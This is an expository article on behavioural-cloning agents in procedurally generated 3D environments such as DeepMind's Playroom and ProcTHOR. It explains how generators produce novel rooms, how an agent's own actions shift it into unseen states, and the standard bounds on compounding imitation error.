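# Imitation-trained agents in procedurally generated 3D worlds: unseen states and tests of generalisation

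## What imitation-trained agents and generated worlds are

An imitation-trained agent is a program that learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Each recording pairs what a demonstrator saw with what the demonstrator did next, and training adjusts the agent until it tends to make the same choices. The demonstrator may be a person or a planning program. A procedurally generated world is a simulated place, such as a house or a game level, that software assembles at random from rules and a stock of parts. Researchers often record demonstrations in many generated rooms, train an agent on the recordings, and then let it act in rooms it has never entered. There it encounters views and situations absent from its training data. How agents behave in such situations, and how well tests predict that behaviour, are open questions in robotics, game playing and the design of simulated assistants.

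The approach is widely used. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes imitation learning as a dominant paradigm for robot manipulation, and adds 1.7 million demonstrations that motion-planning programs produced in mostly generated scenes in simulation. *NitroGen* (2026) applies imitation to 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), scripted experts play automatically generated games, and a vision-based policy copies the experts. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) states the problem of unseen situations especially plainly. It describes a simulated "Playroom" that DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group built and filled with pairs of human players.

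### Policies and behavioural cloning

An agent chooses actions using its policy, a function that gives a probability for each possible action based on what the agent has observed so far. In practice, this function is a neural network. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$ given every observation up to and including time $t$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters.

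The policy needs the history because a single observation seldom contains enough information to choose an action. An agent must still take a table into account after turning away from it, and an instruction from ten seconds ago still applies. Researchers therefore distinguish the state, which is the full condition of the world at a moment, from the observation, which is the part of the state that reaches the agent's camera and text input. They often use the term "unseen states" for what are, strictly, unfamiliar histories of observations.

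Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to train such a policy. It treats imitation as supervised learning: show the network a recorded history, look up what the demonstrator did next, and raise the probability of that action. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t}\mid o_{n,\le t}),$$

where $B$ is the number of recorded episodes in a training batch and $T$ is the last time step of each. A step on which the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 the step adds 0.7, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so the loss punishes confident disagreement with the demonstrator most heavily.

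The DeepMind group derives this formula from a more general aim: to make whole episodes by the agent as probable as whole episodes by the demonstrators. The probability of an episode is a product of factors, some describing how the world responds to actions and the rest describing how the policy picks them. The world's responses do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the optimisation and only the action probabilities remain. Training therefore requires no simulator, and the agent learns, in the group's words, "without acting at all".

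The loss averages the error only over histories that a demonstrator produced, so two policies that agree on all the recorded histories have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. One could instead average the same error over the situations that the agent itself reaches. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, presents this as the objective to aim for when stronger generalisation is the goal. However, the recordings do not show what the demonstrator would have done in those situations. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning in robots, that a low imitation error in current systems does not guarantee success once the policy is in control.

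### Generators, seeds and worlds

Procedural generation, as *DiscoGen* (2026) defines it, means creating levels or environments automatically according to rules instead of by hand. The program that does this is called a generator, and a world is one of its outputs, with a particular layout and arrangement of objects. In game benchmarks, a world is usually called a "level". The generator's choices look random but follow from a starting number, the seed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the seed completely determines the level in Procgen, a well-known set of generated games. Researchers can therefore reset a generator to the same world, which *GriddlyJS* (2022) describes as typical of such environments.

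ProcTHOR, a house generator built by Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), starts from a specification, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room. It cuts an outer boundary, divides the interior into rooms, and adds doors and lights. Next it places furniture on the floor, then windows and paintings on the walls, and finally small objects on top of the furniture. Rules keep the result plausible. For example, a fridge goes against a wall, a television does not go on the floor, and a dining table is placed with its chairs.

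Cost is one reason to generate worlds procedurally. The alternatives are to pay 3D artists to build each scene or to carry special cameras through real buildings, and neither scales well. AI2-iTHOR, an earlier collection of interactive rooms, has 120 scenes, while ProcTHOR produced 10,000 houses in an hour on a workstation with four graphics processors.

Agents can also memorise their training worlds. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of game levels. The agents became competent at the early levels, but randomly shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. These agents learned by trial and error, not by imitation, but a cloned policy can also fit its training worlds too closely. Only new worlds will expose this, and a generator can supply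 any number of them.

Generated worlds also make tests cheaper and easier to repeat. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) argue that physical trials are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. Their *MolmoSpaces* offers more than 230,000 indoor scenes, nearly all generated, for training and testing robots. In their comparisons, simulated scores correlated with real-robot performance at 0.96. This is good evidence that simulation can rank robot policies, at least on tasks like those they checked, though success rates in simulation and on real robots may still differ.

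### The Playroom

The Playroom is a simulated room full of toys and furniture, and a generator builds a new version for each episode. The room is L-shaped, with its two longest walls between 6 and 10 metres. The generator puts up to eight shelves on the walls, positions the doors and windows, and places two to four pieces of furniture around the edge. It scatters two to six small objects on the floor and two to six more on the furniture. There are 23 kinds of small object, including a rubber duck, a hairdryer and a helicopter, and ten kinds of furniture, in ten colours and three sizes. The agent starts anywhere in the room, facing any direction, and the L shape can hide furniture and toys around the corner.

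Two players share each room. One, the "setter", receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a modifier such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter looks around the room, makes up an instruction or question that fits the prompt, and types it. The other player, the "solver", carries out the instruction or answers the question. DeepMind called these exchanges language games and wrote 24 basic prompts for them.

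That freedom produced a lot of variety and some ambiguity. In one episode, a setter who had been looking at a red toy aeroplane asked for "the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard there and lifted it. DeepMind reasonably counted the episode as a success. But behavioural cloning trains the agent to copy the solver's choice of the keyboard, and the loss gives no credit for choosing the aeroplane, which would have been just as correct.

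The group collected 610,608 episodes from human pairs. It used 549,468 for training and set aside 61,140 for validation, which tests the trained network on recordings it had not learned from. Episodes were limited to two minutes and averaged 55 seconds, of which the setter spent about 26 deciding what to ask. The setters typed 320,144 different utterances.

The agent sees a first-person colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, with a box drawn around any object it can grasp. It also receives the other player's words, the last word it produced and, if it is playing setter, the prompt. It has no map or list of the room's contents. One network processes the image, a second combines the image with the text, and a third carries information forward from earlier moments. Fifteen times a second, the policy chooses whether and where to turn its gaze, which movement keys to press, whether to grab or release,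 and whether to emit a word from a vocabulary of about 550. Each choice depends on the ones before it, so that together they form a coherent action. Human players did nothing most of the time, and DeepMind shortened the idle stretches before training.

A single agent learned both roles. DeepMind trained a baseline version by behavioural cloning alone. It trained stronger versions with additional objectives, some of which required the agent to act in the Playroom during training.

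### Three sources of unseen states

DeepMind's paper treats novel observations as inevitable for two reasons. The first is that the space of possible observations is very large, because images have very many dimensions and the parts of rooms and sentences combine in very many ways. The second is that an agent's actions change both the world and what the agent sees next. When the policy faces a history unlike any in the training data, the right response is "nominally undefined", and the network must infer it by generalising. The group's follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which moved the language games to a multi-room "Playhouse", repeats both reasons. It calls the variation in layouts and objects "an inexhaustible source of newness", and says that when the agent departs from the recorded behaviour, it reaches states it has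 never seen.

The claim is correct, but the part about dimensions proves less than it may seem to. One Playroom image consists of 20,736 numbers, and a small step to the left changes many of them. If novelty means any difference from the recordings, almost every history is novel, including those the same human players would produce the next day, so this kind of novelty cannot be what makes an agent fail. The agent's success depends on whether its policy responds to a new history as it does to recorded ones that call for the same action. How likely it is to do so depends a good deal on where the novelty came from.

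Some unseen states come from new draws, which are worlds that were absent from training but were produced by the same generator with the same settings. For example, a test room might have a teddy on top of a wardrobe when the training rooms happened to have the teddy only on the floor. The training and test rooms come from one distribution, so any test room could have turned up in training. A new draw is therefore not a distribution shift in the strict sense, which requires the probabilities themselves to differ between training and use. Kirk and colleagues make the same distinction between test worlds that share the training distribution and those that do not. If an agent does worse on new draws than on its training rooms, it has fitted a finite sample too closely, and the natural remedy is a larger sample. DeepMind's validation episodes are a clear example of new draws, since the recordings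 are unfamiliar but still show human players in control.

Even in a room from the training set, an agent acting on its own encounters situations at different frequencies than human players did. Researchers call these frequencies the state distribution of a policy. For example, a human solver walks up to the table and stops, but an agent that walks slightly too far ends up pressed against the table's edge, with a view that few players ever recorded. Gao and colleagues call this policy-induced distribution shift. It is a full distribution shift because the probabilities of the situations change, even though the rooms are as probable as before. One mistake can also lead to unfamiliar situations where further mistakes are more likely, a process known as compounding error.

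The remaining source is the people who test or use the agent. They may put it in a room with a 12-metre wall, ask for an object in a colour the generator never used, or move it to another world altogether. *SIMA 2* (2025), for instance, reports how a game-playing agent performed in ASKA and Minecraft, two games held out of its training. In these cases the distribution over worlds itself has changed.

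Whether a test room is one of these worlds or a new draw depends on how the researchers built the training set. Suppose no training room contained a red duck on a bed. If that happened by chance during sampling, a test room with one is a new draw. If the researchers removed every such room on purpose and then tested only on red ducks on beds, the test involves a shift, even though the test rooms could be identical in the two cases.

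Other authors divide the problem similarly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes generalising across environments from generalising across states within one environment, and considers both important. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) separate distribution shift caused by the policy from shift caused by an uncertain environment, and give their simulated drone a different mechanism to handle each.

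In ordinary use, both sources of unseen states occur together. When a person asks a trained agent to lift something in a new Playroom, the room is a new draw, and the agent's own actions shift the states it encounters from its first movement onwards. A single success rate cannot separate the two effects. Running the agent in rooms from its training set isolates the effect of its actions, while scoring its predictions on human recordings from new rooms isolates the effect of the new draw.

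## How a generator makes more rooms than any dataset can cover

Even an agent that copied its demonstrators perfectly would keep encountering new worlds. A generator builds each world through a long series of random choices, and each choice multiplies the number of possible results. Deitke and colleagues describe ProcTHOR's choices in enough detail to trace how a house is generated from start to finish. The Playroom is simpler, and DeepMind's appendix gives most of the numbers needed to count its possible rooms.

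### Building a house with ProcTHOR

The generator first picks one of 16 room specifications, each a tree that the developers wrote by hand. In the tree for a house with a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen and living room, the bedroom and bathroom are on one branch and the kitchen and living room are on the other. Rooms on the same branch must connect directly, and so must the two branches. Each room also has a weight that sets its share of the floor. If the bedroom has a weight of 3 and the bathroom a weight of 2, the bedroom takes about 60% of their branch's area.

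The generator then makes the floor plan. In most specifications, it starts by drawing a rectangle whose sides are whole numbers of metres between $3\sqrt{n}-1.5$ and $3\sqrt{n}+1.5$, where $n$ is the number of rooms. For four rooms, each side is 5, 6 or 7 metres. It cuts rectangular pieces out of the corners, two or three on average for a house of this size, which leaves an irregular outline. It divides the area inside between the two branches of the tree, then divides each branch's share into rooms. It then enlarges the whole plan by a random factor between 1.6 and 2.2 to give the agent space to move.

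The specification limits which rooms can have a door between them, so a bathroom, for example, usually gets only one door. The generator leaves the boundary between a kitchen and a living room open 37.5% of the time, puts in an empty door frame equally often, and installs a door the remaining 25% of the time. Walls get one of 40 common paint colours or one of 122 textures such as brick and tile, and in 35% of houses all the walls match. There are 55 floor materials. Each room has a light near the ceiling, and the sky outside the windows is one of 22 that the developers photographed in Seattle and San Francisco at different times of day.

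Placing furniture requires the most rules. The generator has 1,633 models of 108 types of object. For each type, the developers recorded how likely it is to appear in each kind of room, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (nearly always), and whether it can stand in a corner, along a wall or in the middle. The generator divides the free floor into rectangles, usually takes the largest, and picks an item that fits both the space and the rules. It subtracts the item's footprint and a margin for walking, then repeats the process on the remaining floor. In 86.5% of rooms it makes seven passes. Sometimes it places a whole group, such as a table with its chairs, from one of 18 templates. If a chair overlaps the table, the generator samples the group again.

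After placing windows, paintings and televisions on the walls, the generator puts small objects on the furniture. The probabilities for this step come mainly from older rooms that designers furnished by hand, so if mugs often stood on counters in those rooms, they often do in ProcTHOR too. A random adjustment makes some houses tidier than others.

Finally, the generator checks where the agent could go by searching outward from a starting point in 25-centimetre steps. If the agent could reach fewer than five grid positions in any room, the generator discards the house and builds another from the same specification. Deitke and colleagues estimate that the 16 specifications allow more than 100 billion layouts, not counting differences in furniture.

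### What the Playroom varies

The Playroom has fewer rules than ProcTHOR and a much smaller stock.

| | ProcTHOR | Playroom |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | One to ten, all on one floor | One, always L-shaped and at least 4 metres wide |
| Stock | 1,633 models of 108 types | 23 kinds of small object, 10 kinds of furniture |
| Colour | Mostly realistic materials for each type | Any of ten colours on any object |
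| Furniture | In corners, along walls or in the middle, depending on type | Against the walls |
| Small objects | Mostly on the furniture where people keep them | On the floor and on furniture, at random |
| Walls | Paint, brick, tile and other textures | Eight pale shades |

### Counting the rooms

The appendix to *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* lists 23 kinds of small object, ten colours and three sizes, which makes 690 variants. Suppose a room contains ten small objects and the same variant can occur more than once. The number of possible selections is

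$$\binom{690+10-1}{10} = \binom{699}{10} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{21}.$$

A Playroom has between four and twelve small objects, and eight on average if the generator draws the numbers for floor and furniture independently. There are 9.5 billion possible selections of four objects, $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ of eight, and $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ of twelve.

None of these objects has a position yet. An L-shaped room with two outer walls of 8 metres and arms 4 metres wide has 48 square metres of floor, which can be divided into 48 one-metre squares. If five of the ten objects lie on the floor, each in its own square, there are $48 \times 47 \times 46 \times 45 \times 44$, or about 205 million, ways to arrange them. That brings the total to $1.5 \times 10^{30}$, leaving out the furniture, the positions of the other five objects, and the choice of which five go on the floor. The agent can also start in any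 of the 48 squares. If it can face only 12 directions, there are 576 possible first views of each room, and more than $8 \times 10^{32}$ across all rooms.

Even if each of DeepMind's 549,468 training episodes had shown a different selection of ten objects, they would have covered only about one in every $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ possible selections. A dataset a million times larger, also without repeats, would cover about one in every $1.3 \times 10^{10}$.

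The training rooms also almost certainly differ from one another. If the generator draws the number, types, colours and sizes of small objects evenly and independently, the chance that at least two of the 549,468 rooms contain exactly the same small objects is about one in 40. Nearly all of that chance comes from rooms with only four such objects. So in practice, every room the agent enters after training is new as a whole.

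Language adds further variety. The setters produced 320,144 different utterances, about one new sentence for every two episodes. DeepMind counts these as 320,144 unique tasks, but the number of sentences is a poor guide to the number of tasks. It overstates the variety when people word the same request in different ways. The agent's vocabulary includes "closet", "cupboard" and "wardrobe", although the stock contains only a wardrobe. It understates the variety when the same sentence calls for different behaviour in different rooms. "Lift the object next to the magenta table" might mean lifting a keyboard straight ahead in one room and a teddy around the corner in another.

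### The parts repeat

The recordings cover the parts of rooms much better than they cover whole rooms. Leaving size aside, there are only 230 combinations of small object and colour. When DeepMind prepared to withhold orange ducks from training for a later test, it found them in about 23,000 of the 610,608 episodes, or roughly one in 27. If all the combinations were equally likely, orange ducks would appear in about 21,000 episodes. That is close to the actual count, so the other 229 combinations should have appeared about as often.

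The same assumption of even and independent draws also gives an estimate of how many of the 549,468 training rooms contained a given set of coloured objects.

| Particular objects in the same room | Expected training rooms |
|---|---|
| One, such as an orange duck | 19,000 |
| Two, such as an orange duck and a blue keyboard | 620 |
| Three | 19 |
| Four | 0.5 |

The recordings cover single objects and pairs densely but sets of three thinly, and any particular set of four has about an even chance of being missing. However, most instructions in the Playroom concern only one or two objects. An agent told to put the orange duck near the blue keyboard is in a room that no one has seen before, though hundreds of training rooms contained both objects. If its policy responds to the duck, the keyboard and the space between them, and ignores irrelevant objects such as a helicopter on the shelf, the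 room is much more familiar than one would expect from the count of $10^{33}$ views. The policy must still cope with different distances, angles and obstructions.

This is why generalisation is possible in principle. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, work out an ideal case. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, or vector. Suppose that the vector for a coloured object is simply the sum of one vector for the colour and one for the object:

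$$u_{\text{orange duck}} = u_{\text{orange}} + u_{\text{duck}}.$$

A network organised like this can work out a combination that it has never seen from three that it has:

$$u_{\text{orange duck}} = u_{\text{orange car}} + u_{\text{blue duck}} - u_{\text{blue car}}.$$

The two blue terms and the two car terms cancel, leaving orange and duck. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the colour and object vectors are sufficiently independent of each other, seeing each colour and each object in two combinations is enough to classify all the remaining combinations correctly. With 23 objects and ten colours, the network needs 33 vectors instead of 230.

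Networks are not always organised this way. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers on objects with three possible values for each of two properties, and showed them two of the three combinations for each value. The classifiers were nearly perfect on combinations from training, but their accuracy fell on the missing ones, by about 78% for coloured digits, for example. In a harder version with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% after training on four times as many images. Training on more varied combinations helped far more than adding images. When training included over three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest rose above 90% on most of the datasets, and the vectors came close to the additive pattern.

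By that standard the Playroom is a favourable case, since its training data contain every combination of object and colour thousands of times. The comparison is limited, however, because the classifiers only had to name the properties of one object in a simple image, while the agent has to find the object in a cluttered room and walk to it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) adds two conditions. Every component must have occurred in training, and something besides the training loss must favour solutions that treat the components separately, because other solutions can fit the training data just as well. If a generator uses a small, fixed stock of components, a new room almost automatically meets the first condition. The second depends on the network and its training.

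### Why the count says little about difficulty

The number of possible worlds grows exponentially with the number of independent choices, whether or not those choices matter. Just 73 yes-or-no choices are enough to specify one of the $7.2 \times 10^{21}$ selections of ten objects. Painting the ceiling in one of eight shades multiplies the number of rooms by eight without making it any harder to lift a duck. Moving the duck around the corner of the L or adding a second duck in a similar colour makes the task much harder, but both of those rooms were already in the count. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a generator of industrial robot tasks, includes the same warning that distinct layouts do not necessarily require different capabilities from a policy.

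Game designers know the problem as the "10,000 bowls of oatmeal", a phrase from Kate Compton. As *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (2016) explains it, one can easily pour 10,000 bowls in which every oat lies in a different place, but it is very hard to make the differences matter to anyone. Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, give a mathematical account of how this happens. They measure the complexity of a world by the length, in bits, of the shortest program and input that will produce it. If a generator has code of length $|G|$ and can produce $N$ different worlds, the complexity $K^*$ of its most complex world satisfies

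$$\log_2 N \;\le\; K^* \;\le\; |G| + \log_2 N.$$

A designer who wants more complex worlds can write more rules, which increases $|G|$ but takes work. It is easier to let the generator recombine its parts more freely, which increases $N$. But the formula includes only the logarithm of $N$, so each additional bit of complexity gained this way requires doubling the number of worlds. The likely result is a vast number of worlds that look much alike.

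Rabii and Cook are writing about human players, but an agent can fail because of differences that a person would barely notice. Kim and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of an instruction or in a robot's starting pose caused large drops in success for some policies. We cannot tell how hard a set of worlds is for an agent from how many there are or whether a person finds them boring, so we have to run the agent in them.

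### How endless is the supply?

A generator with a seed of fixed length can produce only a finite number of worlds, though researchers often describe generated worlds as unlimited. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced a platform game with a new level for every seed, refers to an "arbitrarily large" supply of training data. Rabii and Cook point out that Minecraft's seed has 64 bits, so the game can produce at most $2^{64}$ worlds, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. If the Playroom's generator used a seed of that length, it could never build most of the ten-object rooms counted above. This limit hardly matters in practice, since no one will train an agent in $10^{19}$ rooms.

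The rules are a much tighter limit. A larger sample adds variety only within them, so it will never produce a round Playroom, a corridor 2 metres wide or a bed in the middle of the floor. The 10,000 ProcTHOR houses all have a single floor, so none has a staircase between floors. According to *HetScene* (2026), generators of this kind depend on manual rules and object libraries, and struggle to capture the unusual arrangements found in real rooms. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that handcrafted rules limit what such systems can produce.

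The stock of object models also limits how unfamiliar a test house can be. Deitke and colleagues divided the models of each common type between training, validation and test houses, so that an agent would meet unfamiliar chairs, for example, during testing. Types with five or fewer models were too small to divide, so their models can appear in any house. A test house with a new floor plan may therefore contain some of the same objects as the training houses.

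Correlations narrow the range further, though often for good reason. ProcTHOR nearly always puts a bed in a bedroom and never puts a fridge in a bathroom. Deitke and colleagues argue that if a toilet could appear anywhere in the house, the agent would face a much harder search. An agent trained in such houses can learn to look for the toilet in the bathroom, which will help in most homes but mislead it where the layout is unusual. The Playroom avoids correlations between colour and object type. Any object can have any colour, so the policy can't use orange to identify a duck and has to use shape.

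Researchers may also use only part of a generator's range. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) describes a survival game whose generator can adjust a very large number of features, but the standard benchmark mainly varies the terrain and keeps the colours, models, sizes and weights of objects fixed. Anyone comparing results across benchmarks should check which features were varied, because the agent may have met only a small part of what the generator can produce.

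Newer systems offer a much wider range. *Infinigen Indoors* (2024) generates its objects procedurally as well as its rooms, so it needs no fixed library, and *SceneSmith* (2026) creates new objects on demand. Kim and colleagues used a language model to help generate 110,000 scenes of 101 types, including museums and cat cafés. They varied the style by giving the model descriptions of different imaginary people. Ai2's *MolmoSpaces, an open ecosystem for embodied AI* (2026) reports that the developers filtered 625,000 object models down to 129,000. About 92,000 of those were suitable for automatic placement, more than 50 times as many objects as ProcTHOR has.

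In one simulator, the scenes made with the language model were more varied than the older procedural houses, but their objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers, passed 65% of the quality tests, compared with 97% in the older houses. Developers can discard or repair what fails, but this selection can reduce variety. *HolidayFactory 1.0* raises the possibility that repeated revision favours layouts that are easy to verify, but its developers have not yet measured this effect.

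Generators that search for a good layout can keep finding the same one. *SceneMosaic* (2026) compared several ways of producing five arrangements of the same objects, across 100 scenes. Independent repeated sampling used the most computation and gave the least diverse results, because it tended to return to one arrangement. Choosing deliberately different layouts from a pool of candidates worked better.

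## How an agent's own actions lead it to unseen states

Suppose the trained agent enters the room with the magenta table and gets the same instruction as the solver who lifted the blue keyboard there. It walks to the table much as the player did, and an outline appears around the keyboard to show that it is within reach. But the agent looks away a moment too soon, the outline disappears, and its grab picks up nothing. For the next second it backs away and looks up, as players usually do after a grab. It now sees a bare wall and has a failed grab in its recent history, a history that few players, perhaps none, ever recorded.

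A person would look back at the table and try again. The agent may do the same if its network generalises well. It may instead stand still, because players who had just lifted something had usually finished the task.

The training loss is nearly the same for these two responses. If histories like this one make up one in every 10,000 recorded steps, a policy that chooses wrongly in all of them has an error rate on the recordings only 0.0001 higher. But an agent that misses half its grasps may spend much of its time in these situations. Validation episodes don't reveal the problem either, because humans played those too.

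Some mistakes also prolong themselves. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. A driver who is braking at one moment is almost always braking at the next, so a policy can predict the recordings very well by repeating the previous action. A policy that has learned to do this keeps braking once it brakes by mistake. DeepMind left past actions out of the Playroom policy's direct inputs, but the agent still sees their effects. An agent that has stopped moving sees a static view, and in the recordings a static view often went with doing nothing, so the agent may stay still.

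### Two state distributions

The argument so far rests on a difference between two sets of situations. Let $d_{\pi^*}^t$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when the demonstrator, $\pi^*$, has chosen every action up to that point, and let $d_\pi^t$ be the distribution when the agent's policy, $\pi$, has chosen them. Averaging over an episode of $T$ steps gives

$$d_{\pi^*} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_{\pi^*}^t, \qquad d_{\pi} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_{\pi}^t.$$

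Policy-induced shift is the difference between $d_{\pi^*}$ and $d_\pi$. The theory usually assumes that the policy has access to the full state. In the Playroom it doesn't, so a "state" has to include the agent's history of observations as well as the room.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a state drawn from $d_{\pi^*}$, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ the same probability for a state drawn from $d_\pi$. Behavioural cloning reduces $\varepsilon$, but the agent's performance depends on what it does in the states it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that when the world's responses are complex and unknown, researchers cannot compute $d_\pi$ and can only sample from it by running the policy. Any change to the policy also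 changes the distribution.

### From one mistake to a quadratic loss

To measure how much a small $\varepsilon$ can worsen performance, suppose that each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step on which the task is going wrong. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. Let $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end if the player or agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and $\pi$ chooses every later action.

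Now imagine that a human player starts the episode and hands the controls to the agent partway through. If the handover comes before the first step, the expected cost is $J(\pi)$. If it comes after the last step, the cost is $J(\pi^*)$. Delaying the handover by one step changes only who makes one choice, in a state that the player's own actions led to. Adding up the effects of all $T$ delays gives a result called the performance difference lemma:

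$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t(s_t)\right],\qquad \Delta_t(s)=Q_t^\pi(s,\pi)-Q_t^\pi(s,\pi^*).$$

Here $s_t$ is a state drawn from $d_{\pi^*}^t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the expected cost that the agent's choice adds. In $Q_t^\pi(s,\pi)$ the agent chooses the action at step $t$, and in $Q_t^\pi(s,\pi^*)$ the player chooses it. The lemma is exact. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses a version of it to argue for imitation before reward-based training, because an agent starting from scratch seldom reaches the states in which experts do well.

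The classical bound follows in two steps. If the agent and the player choose the same action, the difference $\Delta_t$ is zero. If they choose differently, the agent might pay 1 on every remaining step when the player's choice would have cost nothing, so the difference is at most $T$. Writing $\varepsilon_t$ for the probability of disagreement at step $t$, with average $\varepsilon$, we get

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,T=\varepsilon T^2.$$

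Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the episode's length. If each mistake added loss only on the step where it happened, the total would be $\varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states and $T$ is the number of steps. The extra factor of $T$ arises because a mistake can also add loss on every later step.

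A mistake that nobody can repair shows that the bound is tight. Suppose the agent can knock the keyboard into an unreachable gap on its opening step, and does so with probability $\varepsilon T$. It makes no other errors in states that players reach, so its average error rate there is still $\varepsilon$. But with probability $\varepsilon T$ it pays for all $T$ steps, which comes to $\varepsilon T^2$. Ross and colleagues give the total cost in an example with the same arithmetic as

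$$J(\pi)=(1-\varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2.$$

The remaining term covers the episodes in which the agent avoids the mistake. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a world with three states is enough to make the bound tight.

If the risk of an irreparable error is spread evenly over the episode, the expected loss is still about half what it would be if all the risk fell at the start. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an error at each step and an episode of 859 steps, the expected loss is about 36 steps. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the expected loss would be less than a tenth of a step.

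Losses can also grow this way without physical damage. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. It errs with probability $\varepsilon$ when that previous prediction is correct. For 859 items and $\varepsilon=0.001$, their formula gives about 225 expected mistakes. In a test that always supplied the correct previous item, the expected number would be less than one.

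### What the error rate would have to be

Human solvers in the Playroom took 859 steps on average to complete a task, with a standard deviation of 549. If any error caused failure, an agent with error probability $\varepsilon$ at each step would complete an episode of $T$ steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The table gives this probability for episodes of average length and for episodes one standard deviation shorter and longer.

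| Error rate per step | 310 steps | 859 steps | 1,408 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.02% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 0.001 | 73% | 42% | 24% |
| 0.0001 | 97% | 92% | 87% |

An agent that matched the players on 99% of steps would therefore almost never finish an average task, and one that matched them on 99.9% would fail more often than not. These estimates slightly overstate the risk of failure in the Playroom. DeepMind's 859 steps last 28 seconds, and the agent acts 15 times a second, so it makes only about 430 choices. Its chance of success is then 1.3% with an error rate of 1% per choice, and 65% with an error rate of 0.1%.

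Long tasks can also do harm during training. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) studies policies that try to reach a given goal. Its experiments use a perfect planner to break long journeys into short ones, which separates the length of the whole task from the distance to the next goal. Cloned policies that had trained on distant goals were much worse at reaching nearby ones. Making each goal easy to reach therefore doesn't fully undo the effects of training on long journeys.

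### Why most mistakes are not fatal

Real agents do much better than the table suggests, partly because many of their "errors" are harmless. The Playroom agent chooses a gaze direction by picking one of nine squares, then one of nine smaller squares inside it, and so on. If it picks the square next to the player's, the strict count records an error, though the view is nearly the same. Starting to walk one step late also counts as an error. Two people given the same instruction would often differ in these ways and still both complete the task.

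Other mistakes are real but cheap to repair. To measure this, reverse the handover, so that the agent starts the episode and the player takes over. The same reasoning then gives a second form of the lemma, which averages over states that the agent reaches, so that $s_t$ now comes from $d_\pi^t$:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^*(s_t)\right],\qquad \Delta_t^*(s)=Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi)-Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*).$$

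Ross and colleagues show that the loss is at most $uT\varepsilon_\pi$ if no single wrong action adds more than $u$ to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a person needs 30 steps to recover from a missed grasp and $\varepsilon_\pi$ is 0.001, the bound is about 26 lost steps, compared with 738 under the quadratic bound. Foster and colleagues call a similar quantity the recoverability parameter, which is small when a demonstrator can get back on course soon after any wrong action.

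But this bound uses $\varepsilon_\pi$, the error rate in the agent's own states, which the recordings don't measure. A small $u$ therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed. A person can easily retry a missed grasp, so $u$ is small, but an agent that stands still after every miss will fail. Each step it stands still is another mistake that counts towards $\varepsilon_\pi$. The training method DAgger addresses this gap by asking the demonstrator what to do in states the agent has reached.

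Spencer and colleagues connect the two error rates. Suppose the agent is never more than $C$ times as likely as the demonstrators to be in any given state. The loss is then at most

$$\min(TCu\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon),$$

and this bound depends on the error rate in the recordings. With $C=10$ and the other numbers as before, it comes to about 258 steps. If the agent reaches states that no demonstrator ever visits, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound remains. In practical terms, demonstrations that include a few fumbles and recoveries can be worth more than flawless ones. The Playroom's human players presumably supplied some without trying to.

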